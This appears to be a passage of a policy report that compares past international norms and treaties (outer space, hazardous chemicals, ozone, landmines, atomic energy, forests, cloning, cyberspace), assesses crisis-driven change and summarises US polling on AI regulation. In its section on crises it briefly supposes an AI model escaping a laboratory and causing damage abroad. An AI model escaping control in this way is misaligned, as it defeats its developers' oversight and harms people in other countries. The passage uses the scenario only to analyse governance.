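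The superpowers also gave up little under the treaty. Bombs in orbit would have been more expensive and less accurate than missiles on land or in submarines, and critics complained at the time that the negotiators had banned things nobody wanted to do. Two days before the signing, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile designed to travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit. The American defense secretary later argued that such missiles did not violate the treaty, because they did not complete an orbit.

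Spacecraft registration is a smaller but clearer example of a voluntary norm becoming binding. Governments began to report their launches voluntarily in 1962, under a UN resolution of 1961. A convention adopted twelve years later, in 1974, made the reports compulsory. Kolosov counted only 39 parties to it by the end of 1995, but they included the United States, Russia, China and France.

### Trade in hazardous chemicals

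In the 1970s, companies could legally export many pesticides that their own governments had banned. The buyers were often in countries that lacked the laboratories or inspectors to judge the risks. *Circle of Poison*, a 1981 book by the journalists David Weir and Mark Schapiro, drew attention to the trade, and in 1982 campaigners meeting in Malaysia founded the Pesticide Action Network.

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Peter Hough, who has studied the politics of pesticides, says the disaster inspired the first international code on pesticides. Bhopal was a factory accident that had little to do with pesticide exports, so alarm about one danger seems to have helped governments act on a related one.

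The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) issued voluntary guidelines on trade in chemicals in 1987. Campaigners and many developing countries wanted a stronger rule, called prior informed consent. Under this rule, nobody should export a banned or severely restricted chemical unless the importing country's government knows the risks and has agreed to accept it. Drafts of the 1985 code had included the idea, but exporting countries and chemical companies opposed it, and the final text left it out.

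Developing countries, which had a majority in the FAO, kept pressing. The companies' interests also shifted, because exporting countries might otherwise ban such exports altogether, and a procedure that left the choice to the buyer was easier to accept. In 1989 the two organisations added voluntary prior informed consent to both the code and the guidelines.

Under the procedure, a government that banned or severely restricted a chemical to protect health or the environment notified the FAO or UNEP. Experts then prepared a document explaining the risks and the reasons for the ban or restriction. Finally, each participating government announced whether it would accept imports, refuse them or accept them with conditions, and exporting governments were supposed to tell their companies about these decisions and make sure they complied.

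In 1992 the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, made the procedure compulsory for its exporters, which gave European companies a reason to want the same duties for their competitors. The Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro that year set a target of full participation in the procedure by 2000, possibly through a binding agreement. Governments began negotiating one in 1996 and adopted it in Rotterdam in September 1998, nine years after the voluntary procedure began.

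The Rotterdam Convention kept much of the voluntary system that preceded it. According to Hough, it gave legal force to Article 9 of the FAO's code, which deals with information exchange and consent. The treaty's first list of 27 chemicals also came from the voluntary procedure. Governments kept applying a voluntary version, revised to match the treaty, throughout the wait for enough ratifications. The treaty entered into force on 24 February 2004, and its secretariat dates the end of the voluntary procedure to exactly two years later.

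Making the procedure binding also made it harder to list chemicals. Under the voluntary procedure, a ban in one country could be enough to propose a chemical for listing. The treaty requires notifications from two regions of the world, and its members must then agree by consensus. Since 2006, a few governments have used the consensus rule to keep chrysotile asbestos off the list, although the treaty's scientific committee found that it met the criteria.

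Of the four cases, this one best supports the idea that a voluntary trial can prepare governments for binding rules. But the stakes were fairly low, because the treaty requires exporters to respect the buyer's decision and does not ban trade in any chemical. Even so, the United States, which signed it in 1998, has never ratified it.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could damage the ozone layer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up intact to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions that destroy ozone also release the chlorine.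 The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone from CFCs.

American consumers reacted before their government did. Spray cans were the largest use of CFCs in the United States, and people could easily switch to pump sprays, roll-ons or cans with other propellants. Demand for aerosols fell by more than half. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, gave up CFCs in 1975. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The chemical industry fought the hypothesis. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if credible evidence showed they were harmful, but did not accept that such evidence existed.

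The first international text was also nonbinding. In March 1977, a meeting convened by UNEP agreed on a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, which covered research and monitoring but set no limits. Treaty talks began in 1982 and soon divided the main producers. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, which most of them had already banned. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity like the one it already had, which left its factories plenty of room to expand. Each side favored the rule that would require it to change least. Shaffer and Pollack describe this kind of dispute, in which states want a common rule but disagree about which one to adopt.

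The governments postponed the dispute by adopting a framework convention. The Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on research and to take appropriate measures, but it did not limit any chemical. The conference also agreed to keep negotiating a protocol that would set such limits.

Governments agreed on this first treaty before the ozone hole was reported, although many accounts credit the hole with producing it. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their discovery on 16 May 1985, eight weeks after the Vienna conference. They reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the mid-1970s. The news came before the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987, but scientists were still arguing about the cause when governments signed it. Two weeks later, an airborne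 expedition to Antarctica released strong evidence that CFCs were the cause.

Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that the negotiators relied on models of the global ozone layer and did not discuss the hole. The hole may still have influenced ministers and voters, but nobody can say how the talks would have gone without it.

Industry had its own reasons to change its position. Since 1978 American companies had faced a ban that most of their European competitors did not, and a lawsuit by an American environmental group made further domestic rules likely. In September 1986 the main American industry coalition accepted international limits on the growth of CFC production. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. The substitutes for refrigeration would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless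 governments restricted CFCs. A worldwide limit would create that market and bind European producers too.

Some of President Reagan's advisers still opposed strict controls, but government economists calculated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more to the United States than the controls would cost. In Europe, Britain and France defended their producers the longest. The European Community softened its position in 1987 as West Germany pressed for deeper cuts and Britain rotated out of the group leading the Community's delegation.

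The Montreal Protocol froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and required industrialised countries to halve it by 1999. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. The protocol could enter into force only after at least eleven states accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. It therefore could not take effect without major consumers of CFCs, whereas the Council of Europe's AI convention can enter into force without the United States or China.

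The Montreal Protocol came ten and a half years after the World Plan of Action and used almost none of its wording. The plan helped mainly by getting governments to pool their research. Consumer choices and national bans did more, because they showed that people could manage without CFC aerosols and gave American companies an interest in a worldwide rule. The ozone case is therefore good evidence that public awareness and national laws help bring about a treaty, but weak evidence that non-binding international texts do.

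### Landmines

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in October 1992, when six non-governmental organisations agreed to work together. Some of them fitted artificial limbs or cleared minefields, so they could describe the injuries first-hand. The International Committee of the Red Cross joined the call for a ban in 1994, and in January 1997 photographs of Diana, Princess of Wales, in an Angolan minefield appeared around the world. Landmines fit Keck and Sikkink's idea of a promising campaign issue, because the victims were vulnerable and the weapon had obviously caused their injuries.

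Several nonbinding or partial measures came before the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States suspended its exports of the mines in 1992. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same, and in 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban the mines domestically.

The established forum for a treaty on mines was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty body in Geneva. It works by consensus, so any participating state could block a decision, and some of them relied on mines. In 1996 the states agreed on modest new limits, such as requiring some mines to destroy or deactivate themselves, but left mines legal.

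In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference of 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished landmine ban. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), he partnered with campaign groups, formed a coalition of small and middle powers, and deliberately bypassed the UN's consensus procedure. Austria wrote the first drafts. Governments that wanted a ban took part as full members and others could only observe, so opponents had no veto.

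The final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before some duties applied. The conference refused, and the United States did not sign. Britain and France had been reluctant to give up mines completely, but both signed after changing governments in the spring of 1997. A total of 122 countries signed in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, four years after the General Assembly's call for an end to exports. The treaty entered into force in March 1999. Earlier texts contributed little to its wording, because the limits agreed in Geneva regulated mines and the new treaty banned them. The soft stage contributed by showing which governments were willing to accept a complete ban.

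The United States, Russia and China did not join the landmine treaty, but Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that great-power opposition can help a norm take off. She studied that treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. In her account, campaigners and leading governments set off a norm cascade earlier than the usual theory allows, mainly by praising governments that took a lead and wanted to be seen as leaders. Shaming reluctant governments and imitation among peers mattered less at that stage.

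Opposition from great powers might help a campaign. If Washington had led this one, Canada, Norway and South Africa would have received less credit, and the treaty would probably have contained the Korean exception. But great powers also oppose many norms that fail, so their opposition cannot be enough. Because both of Petrova's cases ended in treaties, it is hard to tell how much the opposition added to the work of determined campaigners and governments.

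For about two decades, the treaty seemed to influence even countries that had not joined. According to Global Rift, most of the major holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines for years. The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 severely strained the norm. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in the war. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave, and the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine has declared the treaty suspended for the duration of the war, although Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. The treaty still has 162 members.

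Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The five withdrawals cannot explain that total, since the earliest took effect in the last days of the year, but they are better evidence about how long such a norm lasts. All five countries border Russia and joined between 2003 and 2012, well after the first wave. Norway also borders Russia, but it hosted the Oslo negotiations and has remained a member. Its early commitment may explain why it stayed, although its border with Russia is short and remote, and six countries are too few to be sure.

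### Intervals and conditions

Each interval in the table runs from a non-binding international text on the subject to the first treaty with specific limits or duties. Other starting points would be reasonable. Counting from the 1961 resolution would lengthen the outer space interval to five years, and counting from the Ottawa conference of October 1996 would shorten the landmine interval to fourteen months.

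| Case | Soft text | Treaty | Years between | Few producers | Cheap alternatives | Checkable conduct | Leaders moved first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space | 1963 | 1967 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Chemicals | 1989 | 1998 | 9 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ozone | 1977 | 1987 | 10½ | Yes | For aerosols | Yes | Yes |
| Landmines | 1993 | 1997 | 4 | No | Partly | Mostly | Yes |

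No condition held fully in all four cases. More than fifty countries had produced anti-personnel mines, but few earned much from the trade. In space, neither superpower could usefully go ahead without the other. The most consistent condition was that governments gave up little they valued. Missiles could replace bombs in orbit, pump sprays could replace aerosols, and the chemicals treaty left importing governments free to keep buying.

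Advanced AI meets the first condition fairly well, because few companies can train the most capable systems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Having few producers simplifies negotiation, but such a short lead could make both governments wary of stopping. AI also differs from CFCs because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it at almost no cost.

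The biggest difference is the lack of a cheap alternative. A company can easily make its chatbot identify itself as a machine, so a norm requiring this resembles the ban on CFC aerosols. Governments would give up much more by limiting the capability of AI systems. Finke assumes they would expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. On that assumption, they would accept a limit only if they took the danger very seriously, and Finke supposes a level of concern comparable to that about nuclear war in the 1960s.

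AI conduct can be partly checked. Training the largest models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, so it might be possible to monitor a cap on the computing power used in training, much as the United States tracked satellites. But Finke notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the cap. The systems could therefore become more dangerous even if inspectors confirmed that every data centre had obeyed the rule.

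Leaders have already acted first on AI and human rights, through the Council of Europe's convention. A limit on advanced AI looks more like the outer space case, in which two powers had to agree before other countries' signatures mattered much. The landmine withdrawals show how a treaty can weaken when a feared rival stays outside it. Members must give six months' notice before leaving the landmine treaty and a year's notice before leaving the Outer Space Treaty. Finke recommends only four months' notice for an AI agreement, because a country outside it could build a large data centre in about that time.

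None of the four treaties dealt with a technology that changed as quickly as AI, so the Montreal Protocol's method of revision may be its most useful feature. Members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, without a new round of ratifications. In 1990, less than three years after signing, they used this method to replace the 50% cut in the main CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000.

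## Case histories in which early norms stalled

Non-binding steps came before the treaties on outer space, chemicals, ozone and landmines, but they may be just as common where no treaty followed. Suppose governments had adopted 100 non-binding texts and 20 had led to treaties. A researcher who looked only at the treaties would find a non-binding text before each one and might conclude that such texts work, even though 80 of the 100 led to no treaty. This error is called selection bias, and the usual correction is to study the failures as well.

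In 1946 governments tried and failed to put atomic energy under international control, even though the public was alarmed and many experts agreed on what to do. They tried to write treaties on forests in the early 1990s and on human cloning a decade later, but settled for non-binding texts both times. In 2015 they adopted norms for their own conduct in cyberspace, and they still disagree about whether a treaty should follow.

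### The Baruch Plan

American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. A year later, *The New Yorker* gave a whole issue to John Hersey's account of six survivors, and physicists who had built the bomb were campaigning for international control. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, passed without opposing votes on 24 January 1946, had already created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose, among other things, how to eliminate atomic weapons. The Soviet delegate called the resolution the "first important act" of the UN's joint efforts for peace, according to a report in the National Library of New Zealand.

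By March 1946, a group of American experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had drawn up a plan. They concluded that inspection alone would fail, because the same mines and plants could supply either power stations or bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium and run every dangerous plant. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a version of this plan to the commission on 14 June. He added that the authority should punish violators and that no country should be able to veto the punishment.

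The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed to ban the weapons at once and destroy all stocks within three months of a treaty's ratification, while keeping the Security Council veto over any control system, according to a US government chronology published by ICAAD, an advocacy group. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project under the American plan while the United States was still armed. The Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what Soviet engineers were building.

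Baruch made the dispute harder to settle. Time's *Atomic Age* said he treated the slightest suggested change as an outrage, and most of the commission's twelve members resisted his demand for a quick vote. He eventually accepted a Canadian compromise. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946) reported that the commission approved the plan in principle on 20 December by 10 votes to 0, with Poland abstaining, after the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had withdrawn from the discussion. On 30 December the commission adopted its full report by 10 to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable the delegation sent that evening, reported Gromyko's objections that the veto proposals amounted to rewriting the UN Charter and that a ban on the weapons should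 come first.

The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in November 1948 by 40 votes to 6, but the Soviet Union still tested its own bomb the following August. In December 1950 a further resolution passed by 47 votes to 5, according to the voting record of the UN General Assembly's *International control of atomic energy* (1950). The 47 were 78% of the UN's 60 members, far more than the third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point, but they did not include the Soviet Union, the one critical state that still had to be persuaded.

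Historians disagree about why the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Among them, Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Soviet delegates complained at the time that the United States would control the new authority through a reliable voting majority.

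A fairer plan might have failed too. Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. The experts' agreement was also narrower than it looked, because the scientists behind the plan were mostly American. Their Soviet counterparts were building a bomb for Stalin, so no epistemic community advised both governments.

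Governments did agree on a narrower nuclear treaty in 1968, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. In 1961, the UN General Assembly had unanimously adopted a nonbinding Irish resolution calling for such a treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from joining them. Efforts to control nuclear weapons therefore failed in one case and succeeded in another, and the main difference was whether the leading powers wanted the same thing.

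### The forest principles

In July 1990 the leaders of the G7 called for a treaty on forests in time for the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Malaysia and India led the opposition. They argued that forests lie inside national borders, that rich countries had already cleared many of their own, and that a treaty would make tropical countries store carbon from rich countries' fuel without being paid for it. Diplomats gave up on a treaty during 1991.

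In June 1992 the Rio Earth Summit adopted a set of forest principles instead of a treaty, as a compromise between governments that had wanted one and those that had opposed outside interference. The title begins "Non-legally binding authoritative statement". The principles affirm every state's sovereign right to exploit its forests and encourage states to manage them sustainably.

Governments did sign treaties on climate change and biodiversity at the same conference. Agenda 21, the summit's non-binding plan of action, also called for a treaty on desertification, which governments adopted two years later. African governments badly wanted that treaty, and few others saw a reason to stop it. The forest and desertification texts had the same legal status and came from the same governments in the same two weeks, so legal status cannot explain why only one led to a treaty.

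Forest talks have continued ever since. The UN set up a panel on forests in 1995, a second body in 1997 and a permanent forum in 2000, and the General Assembly adopted another non-binding instrument in 2007. By the mid-1990s Malaysia had come to support a treaty, partly because common standards might protect its timber exports from boycotts, while the United States had come to oppose one. Many environmental groups also came to oppose a treaty because they feared it would make weak logging standards permanent.

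The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov has argued that governments kept the forest talks going because they felt obliged to be seen cooperating on the environment, and that they deliberately gave the UN forum little power. If so, a norm in favour of international cooperation helped produce an institution that did little. The case is good evidence that a non-binding process can absorb diplomatic effort for decades, but weaker evidence that the process prevented a treaty, because opponents had already blocked one in 1991.

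### The cloning declaration

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. That November, UNESCO's member states agreed without a vote that nobody should clone humans to produce babies. In August 2001, France and Germany asked the UN for a worldwide treaty banning the practice. Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, so a treaty seemed very likely.

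Talks on a treaty to ban cloning babies broke down over research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and never implant it in a womb. The United States, Costa Rica and many Catholic countries wanted to ban research cloning too, and feared that a treaty limited to babies would imply it was acceptable. Britain, Belgium, China and others wanted to allow the research and would not have joined a total ban.

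In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone work on a treaty on human cloning for two years. The full Assembly later shortened the delay to one year. A year later governments abandoned the treaty and began work on a declaration, which the Assembly adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration asks states to ban all human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Opponents of research cloning believed this wording covered all research cloning, but a government that disagreed could say its own research was compatible with both.

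The 84 supporters made up 44% of the UN's members, again more than a third, but no cascade followed. Britain voted against the declaration and said its research would continue. A divided vote may even weaken a norm, since it records how many governments reject it.

Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning, and nobody has shown that a cloned baby has ever been born. This narrow norm appears to have held without a worldwide treaty, but it has hardly been tested, because cloning mammals often goes wrong and few people want a cloned child.

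### Eleven norms for cyberspace

Russia first raised information security at the UN in 1998, and groups of government experts began meeting in 2004. In 2015 experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. The General Assembly endorsed them by consensus later that year, according to the *EU Statement* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

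In *A UN Effect?*, Pawlak and Rupp (2026) divide the norms into eight things states should do and three they should not. States should cooperate on security, consider all relevant information after an incident, help one another fight crime and terrorism, respect human rights, protect their own critical infrastructure, answer requests for help, keep supply chains secure and report software flaws. They should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, harm its emergency response teams (the specialists who deal with cyberattacks), or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful attacks.

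On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly passed its resolution, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Devanny (2025) argues in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* that governments routinely flout the three prohibitions, which could undermine confidence in the whole process. He cites the growth of cybercrime and governments hiding software in other countries' infrastructure for possible later use.

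The second example shows how hard compliance is to judge. The infrastructure norm covers activity that intentionally damages or impairs a service in breach of international law, so a government could argue that planting software without activating it does neither. Attackers also hide their identity, and nobody knows how many attacks the norms may have deterred.

There is some evidence that the norms matter. *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that France and Czechia have cited them when publicly blaming other states for attacks. Pawlak and Rupp found 55 EU activities that put the norms into practice, with more done about the positive duties than about the prohibitions. But they counted any measure whose aims matched a norm, whether or not the EU had adopted it for that reason, so their count shows that EU policy agrees with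 the norms but not that the norms changed it.

Pawlak and Rupp name only five governments that have published a systematic account of what they are doing, and Russia's account refers to a different list of norms. Khotcholava (2026) reports in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* that only 37 states, about one in five, had published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace by October 2026.

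The UN talks now have a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which governments agreed to create in July 2025. It held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that the forum works by consensus and inherited the old dispute about a treaty. Governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. Any one government could block an applicant without giving a reason. Two working groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026.

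Russia, Iran and Cuba want binding rules, though their side is most often accused of breaking the existing norms. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), published by the Russian information-security association NAMIB, reports that the Russian delegation pressed for binding rules again in July. EU governments, which are among the norms' strongest supporters, resist a treaty. They reply that existing international law is sufficient and that states should first carry out the norms they have already accepted. Western governments have also long worried that a Russian-designed treaty would help states control what people say online.

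### Did the soft texts replace treaties?

A nonbinding text replaces a treaty if governments would have agreed on the treaty without it. The order of events is a first check, because a text adopted after treaty talks collapsed cannot have caused the collapse.

| Case | Treaty effort | Soft text | Few producers | Cheap alternatives | Checkable conduct | Leaders moved first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
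| Atomic energy | Blocked from 1946 | None in its place | Yes | No | With inspections | No |
| Forests | Dropped in 1991 | 1992 | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Human cloning | Dropped in 2004 | 2005 | Yes | For making babies | Partly | Yes |
| Cyberspace | Never got started | 2015 | No | No | Rarely | No |

The effort to put atomic energy under international control failed, and no nonbinding text took its place. With forests and cloning, countries adopted nonbinding texts as a lesser substitute after the treaties had failed. The disagreement that blocked each treaty also made the nonbinding text attractive, so a researcher who noticed that such texts often appear where treaties are missing could easily conclude, wrongly, that the texts prevented the treaties.

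The cyber norms come closest to replacing a treaty. Devanny says governments chose norms because they had ruled out a treaty, and the norms now give treaty opponents a respectable argument for waiting. Shaffer and Pollack's theory predicts this kind of blocking. But Western governments strongly objected to a Russian treaty before 2015 and would probably have refused one anyway. The forest forum and the cyber norms may have made it easier to stop pursuing a treaty, which is a real drawback, but neither case shows that a treaty could have been reached.

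The last four columns repeat the conditions used for the successful treaties. Governments usually gave up little of value in those treaties, but in three of the four failures they would have had to give up something they valued highly: the bomb, timber and farmland, or a cheap way to spy on and sabotage rivals. Cloning is the most instructive case because it is the exception. Governments would have given up almost nothing by banning cloned babies, but those that wanted a wider ban would not accept a narrow one. Advocates of an AI treaty could make the same mistake if they refused to settle an agreed point, such as a ban on fully automated nuclear launch, until governments also agreed on a harder one.

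### Does major change need a crisis?

Some experts think the design of early norms matters less than whether something goes badly wrong. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second to the United Nations, and he traces the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chesterman, a lawyer at the National University of Singapore, was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, so he has seen firsthand an attempt to build norms without a crisis.

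Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a more guarded version of the argument in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the British think tank Chatham House. The United States does not want to constrain its AI companies by treaty, and China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential models. They think better summits and clearer principles will not change this, so rapid progress may have to wait until the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore.

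Not every important treaty has needed a crisis. Landmines injured people steadily for decades, and no single disaster preceded the ban. Chesterman himself mentions the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action, and notes that human rights norms grew from commitments that were wide before they were deep. He could reply that his claim covers only changes to the institutions of global order, which these were not. That narrower claim is easier to defend, but it does not rule out an ordinary AI treaty without a crisis.

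A crisis isn't enough to produce lasting international institutions. Hiroshima showed the danger of nuclear weapons about as clearly as anything could, and the Baruch Plan still failed. The Great Depression led to a world economic conference in London in 1933, which collapsed within weeks. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, but Chatham House finds that the pandemic produced little or no lasting international machinery, and that the 2025 pandemic agreement leaves critical matters either non-binding or unaddressed. Lists of institutions created in crises suffer from selection bias because they leave out cases like these.

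Chatham House studied the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, and concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when it hurts all the major powers about equally, its cause is clear, experts have authority, and suitable institutions already exist. The financial crisis met these conditions and led to better soft law, but no major treaty. Its best-known international results were the Basel III standards for banks and a new Financial Stability Board, neither of which is legally binding on states. Governments did turn the standards into national law.

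An AI crisis might not meet the same conditions. If a model escaped from a laboratory in one country and caused damage in another, the two governments could dispute what had happened and who was to blame, as they did over the origins of COVID-19. A strategy that depends on a crisis also works only if the first one is survivable.

### Whether groundwork helps when a crisis comes

Supporters of early norms can accept much of the crisis argument and still defend their work, because ministers have little time in a crisis and use whatever is ready. Chatham House agrees that crises more often activate existing mechanisms than create new ones, and recommends drafting AI treaty texts in advance, with agreed red lines.

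The Chernobyl disaster is the best evidence that stalled voluntary norms can still help governments agree on a treaty later. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and by 26 September governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. They moved this quickly partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which governments had been unwilling to make binding before the accident. A broader treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations took until 1994, because there was less existing text to draw on and governments had more to lose.

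Chemical weapons are an older example. European powers agreed in 1899 not to use shells designed to spread poison gas, but they broke the spirit of that agreement on a huge scale during the First World War. The 1899 ban still gave diplomats a precedent for the new one they wrote in 1925.

In May 2017, the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Investigators later linked it to North Korea. The eleven UN norms for state behaviour in cyberspace were less than two years old and covered attacks of this kind. Chatham House thinks the attack helped clarify that hospitals are off limits, but the UN's group of experts met the following month and could not agree on a report. Devanny sees no evidence that growing public concern about cyberattacks has made diplomacy more successful. COVID-19 also struck when the World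 Health Organization and binding health regulations were already in place.

Chatham House attributes such failures to institutions that were too weak. This may be true, but it is hard to test if people judge an institution's strength by how it performed. A better explanation may be how much the prepared text required of governments. The Chernobyl conventions required them to report accidents and offer help, which was a small burden. The plan prepared in 1946 would have required them to hand over their most powerful weapon. On this evidence, a serious AI accident could quickly turn a draft agreement on reporting incidents into law, but a draft limit on capabilities would still face the objections it faces today.

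### How much the cases can prove

The report includes four successes and four failures by choice, so the even split is not evidence of how often early norms lead to treaties. Estimating that rate would require listing every non-binding text from some period and tracing what became of each. The judgements about costs and alternatives also rely on hindsight.

A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. The Baruch Plan shows that public alarm and expert agreement do not guarantee a treaty, and the landmine ban shows that a treaty does not always need a sudden crisis. Hatz makes a related point about nuclear history. AI differs from the bomb in many ways and need not follow the same path, but knowing that history can help people avoid particular mistakes or consider a wider range of options.

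## Surveys and experiments on public awareness of AI risk

Public pressure helped bring about the treaties on ozone and landmines, but the alarm that followed Hiroshima did not produce a treaty on atomic energy. How much public concern can help lead to AI rules depends on what people want, how much it matters to them, and whether new information changes their minds. Polls provide good evidence of what people want, at least in the United States, but the evidence on the other two points is more limited.

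### What Americans want

By autumn 2026, most Americans were worried about AI and wanted stricter rules for it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed.

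The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults in the last week of September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half considered competing with China that important, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

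People who are familiar with AI still seem to want it regulated. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of all respondents and 62% of frequent AI users wanted more regulation, although the frequent users were much more hopeful about the technology.

### How wording changes the answer

Support for stopping AI development depends on the alternatives a pollster offers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. A year later, Quinnipiac offered people four options for the pace of development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate their systems' safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Worry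 about AI had probably grown in the meantime, so the question format likely explains much of the difference. Many people will accept a pause when the only alternative is to reject it, but prefer a milder measure when one is offered.

Support for mandatory safety standards holds up better. In June 2026, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. In every pair that included the standards, more respondents chose them than the alternative.

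Wording matters even more in questions about international oversight. In spring 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*) asked 2,000 American adults how important it was that "a responsible entity" should oversee the most capable AI systems. About 78% rated it at 6 or more out of 10, but few people would object to oversight by an entity described as responsible. The next question, about whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems, was more revealing. "None of the above" was the most common answer, but more than half of those who picked another option chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies.

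Navigator Research asked whom people trusted to regulate AI and let them pick three answers. Independent experts were the most common choice, at 48%. Only 21% chose an international organisation, "such as one run by the United Nations", no more than the share who chose AI companies. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, international scientific organisations were among the top choices to decide how advanced AI should develop. Americans may prefer international expertise to UN authority, but the surveys differ in too many ways to be sure.

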